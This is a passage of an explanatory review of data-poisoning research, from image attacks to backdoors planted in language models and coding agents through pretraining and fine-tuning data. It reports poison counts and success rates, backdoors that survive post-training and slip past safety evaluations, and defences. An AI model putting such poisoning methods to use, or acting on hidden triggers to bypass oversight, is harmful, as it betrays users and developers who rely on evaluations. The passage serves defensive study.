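Many poisoning attacks fail even when the victim has no special defence. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced several earlier attacks under conditions close to those in the original papers, then changed one detail at a time. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials under the initial conditions, but in only 51% once the victim used the usual form of gradient descent with random crops and flips. It succeeded in 7% when they mirrored the target picture, so an attacker may need more than a picture similar to the one a real scanner takes. Three of the four attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time when the victim's network had a different design from the attacker's. Some supposedly clean-label images were also visibly distorted, including one of a cat that was no longer recognisable.

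Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that many of these methods pose no practical threat, but some recent ones deserve concern. *Witches' Brew*, one of the stronger methods, led their CIFAR-10 benchmark for networks trained from scratch. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, it succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 44% for *Bullseye Polytope*.

A victim can't count on a change in training to weaken these attacks, because an attacker who anticipates the change can often allow for it. *Witches' Brew* does this for crops and flips, and its adaptive version does it for mixup.

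### Why protected data becomes easier to use

Geiping and colleagues, citing work by Radiya-Dixit and Tramèr, point out that the victim of an availability attack can measure how much accuracy the model has lost and adjust the training to recover it. The victim of a targeted or backdoor attack has no such signal, so can't tell whether a defence has worked.

A company that poisons its users' photographs to protect them can improve its method for new uploads, but it cannot change the copies a scraper has already taken. The scraper can keep those copies for years and try each new defence as researchers publish it, using a few clean pictures to check the results, until one works. By 2021 adversarial training already worked to some extent against every availability attack on deep networks that Fowl and colleagues knew of, though it required much more computation and considerably reduced accuracy.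 They add that a scraper may also have clean photographs from before the company began altering them, or from another source.

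## Poisoning of language models trained on web data

In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. Attackers face different conditions here than in Fowl's image experiments. They can change a pixel by an amount too small for anyone to notice, but text is discrete, so a small perturbation bound can't keep the poison hidden. However, they can add whole documents instead of altering existing ones. These documents need no labels, because the model learns to predict each next token, which the attacker also chooses. An attacker can therefore write the unwanted behaviour directly into the training text, whereas Fowl's clean-label attacks had to produce it indirectly.

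Language models also go through post-training, which turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. The effects of anything an outsider plants in web text have to last through this training, which usually uses data that the outsider can't reach.

The categories from image research also fit language models less well. They divide attacks by whether the poisoned classifier gives a particular wrong label or any wrong label. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that these categories don't cover models that write text, where an attacker may want to insert a single word or change the ideas an answer expresses.

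### How outsiders' text reaches the training data

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and a snapshot of the site preserves a bad edit even if a moderator removes it an hour later. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues put that at about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

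Wikipedia is only a small part of what models train on, and developers filter web text before using it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) show that outsiders can also inject text at scale through public discussion interfaces, such as comment sections, on websites they don't own. Their method, HalfLife, estimates whether such text ends up in the training data after crawling and filtering.

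Post-training data is harder for outsiders to tamper with, because developers usually curate it privately. Souly and colleagues note that some of it comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. Developers also take a risk when they download datasets or checkpoints (saved copies of a model). Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft warn in *Trained to betray* (2026) that poisoned versions of either can make coding agents run malicious code.

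### Gradient matching for text

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) is the closest counterpart to Fowl's methods. It aims to let a dataset's owner detect whether someone has trained a language model on the dataset. The owner picks a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and adds poisoned texts that teach the model to follow the prompt with the response. The owner crafts these texts using gradient matching, so that training on them updates the model in nearly the same direction as training on the secret sequence would, even though that sequence never appears in the training data.

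Words can't be changed by small amounts, so Bouaziz and colleagues let each position in a poisoned text hold a weighted blend of all possible tokens. They gradually adjusted the weights to improve the match, measured by the same cosine similarity as in *Witches' Brew*, then drew actual tokens from the result. They credit the approach to *Data Taggants*, an image method by three of the same researchers, and cite neither *Witches' Brew* nor any other paper by Fowl, so any influence from his work is indirect.

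They tested models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and poisoned less than 0.005% of the tokens. To check for the secret, the owner gives the model the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the secret response is among, say, the model's 20 most likely predictions. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so a model trained without the poison would pass this test for a given token 0.04% of the time. With four secrets of five tokens each, the largest model matched so often that the probability of that many matches by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. Its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

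Bouaziz and colleagues call this backdooring, but it is more like a targeted attack because it affects the response to one fixed input. The main advantage of gradient matching on images is that the poison looks normal. This attack loses that advantage because the poisoned texts are jumbles of unrelated words, and an off-the-shelf quality filter classified all of them as low quality. Putting the secret directly into the training data taught it to the model more effectively, but a developer could counter this by stopping the model from repeating training text word for word.

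### A fixed number of documents

Souly and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. The documents, made without gradient matching, taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Larger models normally train on more text, so half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The other 36, which were all of the two smallest sizes, trained on half or double that amount.

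The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. Souly and colleagues judged success by how much the trigger increased perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. An increase of 50 meant that the text had visibly deteriorated, and with 250 or 500 documents the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion tokens. If the attack instead needed a fixed share of the data, such as the 0.1% in earlier pretraining experiments, an attacker would have to place about 155,000 documents of the same length to poison the largest model, and more for larger training sets. With a fixed count, the attacker's work stays the same as training sets grow, while more websites could carry the documents. A low percentage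 may therefore reflect only the size of the training set, so it is a poor measure of how hard the attack is.

Fowl's targeted attack may follow a similar pattern. It needed only slightly more poisoned images in ImageNet than in CIFAR-10, although ImageNet is more than 20 times larger. The comparison is loose, because the success rates, image sizes and perturbation bounds also differed.

Souly and colleagues call their gibberish attack "denial-of-service", but it is a backdoor rather than an availability attack, because the model writes normally without the trigger. They chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. It would be much less useful to an attacker than a backdoor that makes the model obey harmful instructions. They did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training.

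Some evidence suggests that such backdoors fade. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. When they continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

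They also poisoned fine-tuning data so that an assistant with 8 billion parameters would comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples required.

### Backdoors in agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and followed it through the whole training process. Their agents carry out users' requests by writing terminal commands, and the backdoor makes an agent issue a command that the attacker chose. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, was poison. They then post-trained the models on only clean data, using examples of good answers, preference training on pairs of answers with one marked as better, and automatically graded practice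 on terminal tasks.

They compared two kinds of trigger. An ordinary trigger is innocent-looking text that comes up by itself in the work of the people under attack. A rare trigger is a string that normal text doesn't contain, so the attacker has to get the agent to read it, for example on a web page. The agent attempted each test request 32 times. The table gives the share of requests on which at least one attempt produced the attacker's command, and the share of single attempts that did so, after all post-training:

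| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, any of 32 | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues prefer the any-of-32 figure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. For a single user making a single request, the per-attempt success rate is the relevant figure. Successes with the rare trigger also cluster on certain requests. If every attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of success, about 44% of requests would produce at least one success in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did.

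Success rose with model size for both triggers, although all three models trained on the same amount of text and poison. Hu and colleagues expect much larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but they couldn't afford to test this. Results also varied widely between training runs. With the ordinary trigger, the any-of-32 rate for the middle-sized model ranged from 24% to 84% across three runs.

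This backdoor needed far more poison than the gibberish did. Hu and colleagues reduced the amount of poison for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger, using one run at each level. The any-of-32 rate fell from 20.0% to 0.8% when the poison share dropped from 0.1% to 0.01%. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it was 1.4%, a slight rise they attribute to noise. The 250-document figure therefore doesn't carry over to every behaviour, though a little of the effect remained at the lowest level.

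### Why post-training removes some backdoors

The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted persisted through clean post-training. With the ordinary trigger, the largest model's any-of-32 rate was 30% right after pretraining. It rose to 92% after the model learned the format of conversations, and stayed there through preference training and practice on tasks.

In June 2026, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues found the opposite for a different backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, they poisoned the examples of good answers so that models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters would comply with harmful requests after a trigger phrase. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples, or about 90 of them, gave the attack a success rate above 90%, but clean preference training then cut that rate to nearly zero in every model.

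The two results are compatible. Both teams took their preference data from the same public collection of human judgements about harmless answers. This data trains a model to refuse harmful requests, which is the behaviour that Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor had disabled. It has little to do with terminal commands, so training on it would do little to change how Hu and colleagues' agents behaved. The results may also differ because the poison entered at different stages, and neither paper separates the two explanations.

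Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training had deactivated the backdoor without erasing it. When they poisoned the preference data as well, the backdoor returned. In one pipeline, poisoning 5% of the preference data had no meaningful effect alone but worked on a model that already carried the fine-tuning poison, so testing each stage separately would make both attacks look harmless.

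Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known work on whether backdoors persist, has nearly the same name as Fowl's image attack, *Sleeper Agent*. Fowl and his co-authors played an outsider who slips altered pictures into a training set. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in the Anthropic paper, acted as the developers and deliberately fine-tuned backdoors into their own language models, including one for writing malicious code. These backdoors survived later safety training and were more likely to do so in larger models. This is evidence about how hard it is to remove a backdoor. The pretraining experiments address whether an outsider could insert one.

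### What evaluations can miss

AI developers test a model's abilities and behaviour before release to decide whether it is safe. Hu and colleagues found that capability tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, the poisoned and clean models were also about equally good at terminal tasks. The poisoned agents never produced the attacker's command on a standard set of terminal requests, and produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the attack's own test requests with the trigger removed.

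Fowl's backdoored classifiers passed accuracy tests because the test inputs did not include the trigger. A safety evaluation will likewise miss a backdoor unless the evaluators happen to include its trigger, and they have no reason to single out one that looks ordinary. A model can therefore pass all its evaluations and still contain unwanted behaviour that an outsider can set off. This is more dangerous in an agent than in a classifier, because an agent can act on a user's computer rather than only give a wrong label.

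### Defences for language models

Filtering is the obvious defence and would have removed all the poison in *Winter Soldier*, but it is less promising against text that reads normally. When an attack needs only a small number of documents, a filter also has to catch nearly all the poisoned ones. If an attacker places 10,000 documents and needs 250, the attack can succeed even if the filter catches 97.5% of them.

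A developer can also rewrite the training text in the hope of destroying whatever the poison depends on. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, had one language model rewrite every example before another model trained on it. For each example, their method finds similar harmless ones in a trusted collection and shows them to the rewriting model as a guide. They tried it against five backdoor attacks on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

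| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| Rewriting with harmless examples as a guide | 30.7% |
| Rewriting without such examples | 40.2% |
| CleanGen, which filters suspicious tokens as the model writes | 49.0% |
| CROW, which changes the training procedure | 68.6% |
| Storing the model's parameters less precisely | 71.5% |

Rewriting with a guide increased the total running time by 38.5% in one test, compared with 619% for CleanGen. The fine-tuned models did as well as before on ordinary language tasks, so Halloran and Bhatt avoided the loss of accuracy that weakened most image defences. They also prove that using harmless examples makes a harmless rewrite more likely, but not by how much. An attack that succeeds nearly a third of the time is still a serious problem. These tests covered only fine-tuning, and rewriting a pretraining corpus of billions or trillions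 of tokens would be a much larger job.

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what an agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent must issue a command before any harm occurs. The developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it as few permissions as possible, and require a person to approve risky commands. These measures protect against harmful actions but not against a backdoor that makes a chatbot give slanted or false answers.

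### Could activists make models worse in general?

Some people now try to poison web data openly, as a protest. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a project launched in January 2026 to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The project gives website owners links to hide in their pages, and these links lead AI companies' crawlers to an almost endless supply of faulty computer code. Landymore notes that nobody yet knows how many sites will take part or how easily companies can filter the code out. In August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing movement with the same goal of making future models less useful.

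AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group on the subject had 46,000 followers. It also says that coordinated groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can repeat false claims from a web page it has just retrieved, so the incident doesn't show that anyone had changed a model through its training.

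These activists want an availability attack, and the small numbers of poisoned documents that sufficed in the backdoor experiments don't apply to it. Clean text seldom contains a backdoor's trigger, so training on it does little to weaken the backdoor. But a model trained on some faulty code is also trained on a great deal of working code, from which it learns the right patterns. In Fowl's image experiments, poisoning a fifth of the data lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Even 1% of a trillion-token corpus would be 10 billion tokens, or about 6 million documents as long as those of Souly and colleagues, and they would all have to get past the filters.

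One recent result for text suggests the opposite. In *TextCloak*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to rewrite questions so that they still read naturally but degrade any model fine-tuned on them. Across six datasets, an 8-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 69.4% to 51.7%. Mixing in clean data barely weakened the effect. When only 20% of the fine-tuning examples were rewritten and the rest were clean text from a similar dataset, accuracy on a set of science questions still fell from 91.2% to 40.8%.

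That experiment fine-tuned an already capable model on only 1,000 examples, so it is weak evidence about pretraining, which uses billions of tokens of clean text. Scores fell by 54 points on the science questions but only 4 on mathematics. Some of the damage may come from fragile fine-tuning and not from the rewriting. In one of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, adding five random tokens to each example cut a larger model's score from 55.6% to 12.3%, a bigger drop than *TextCloak* caused. A developer would notice losses of this size on an ordinary test and could go back to the model from before fine-tuning.
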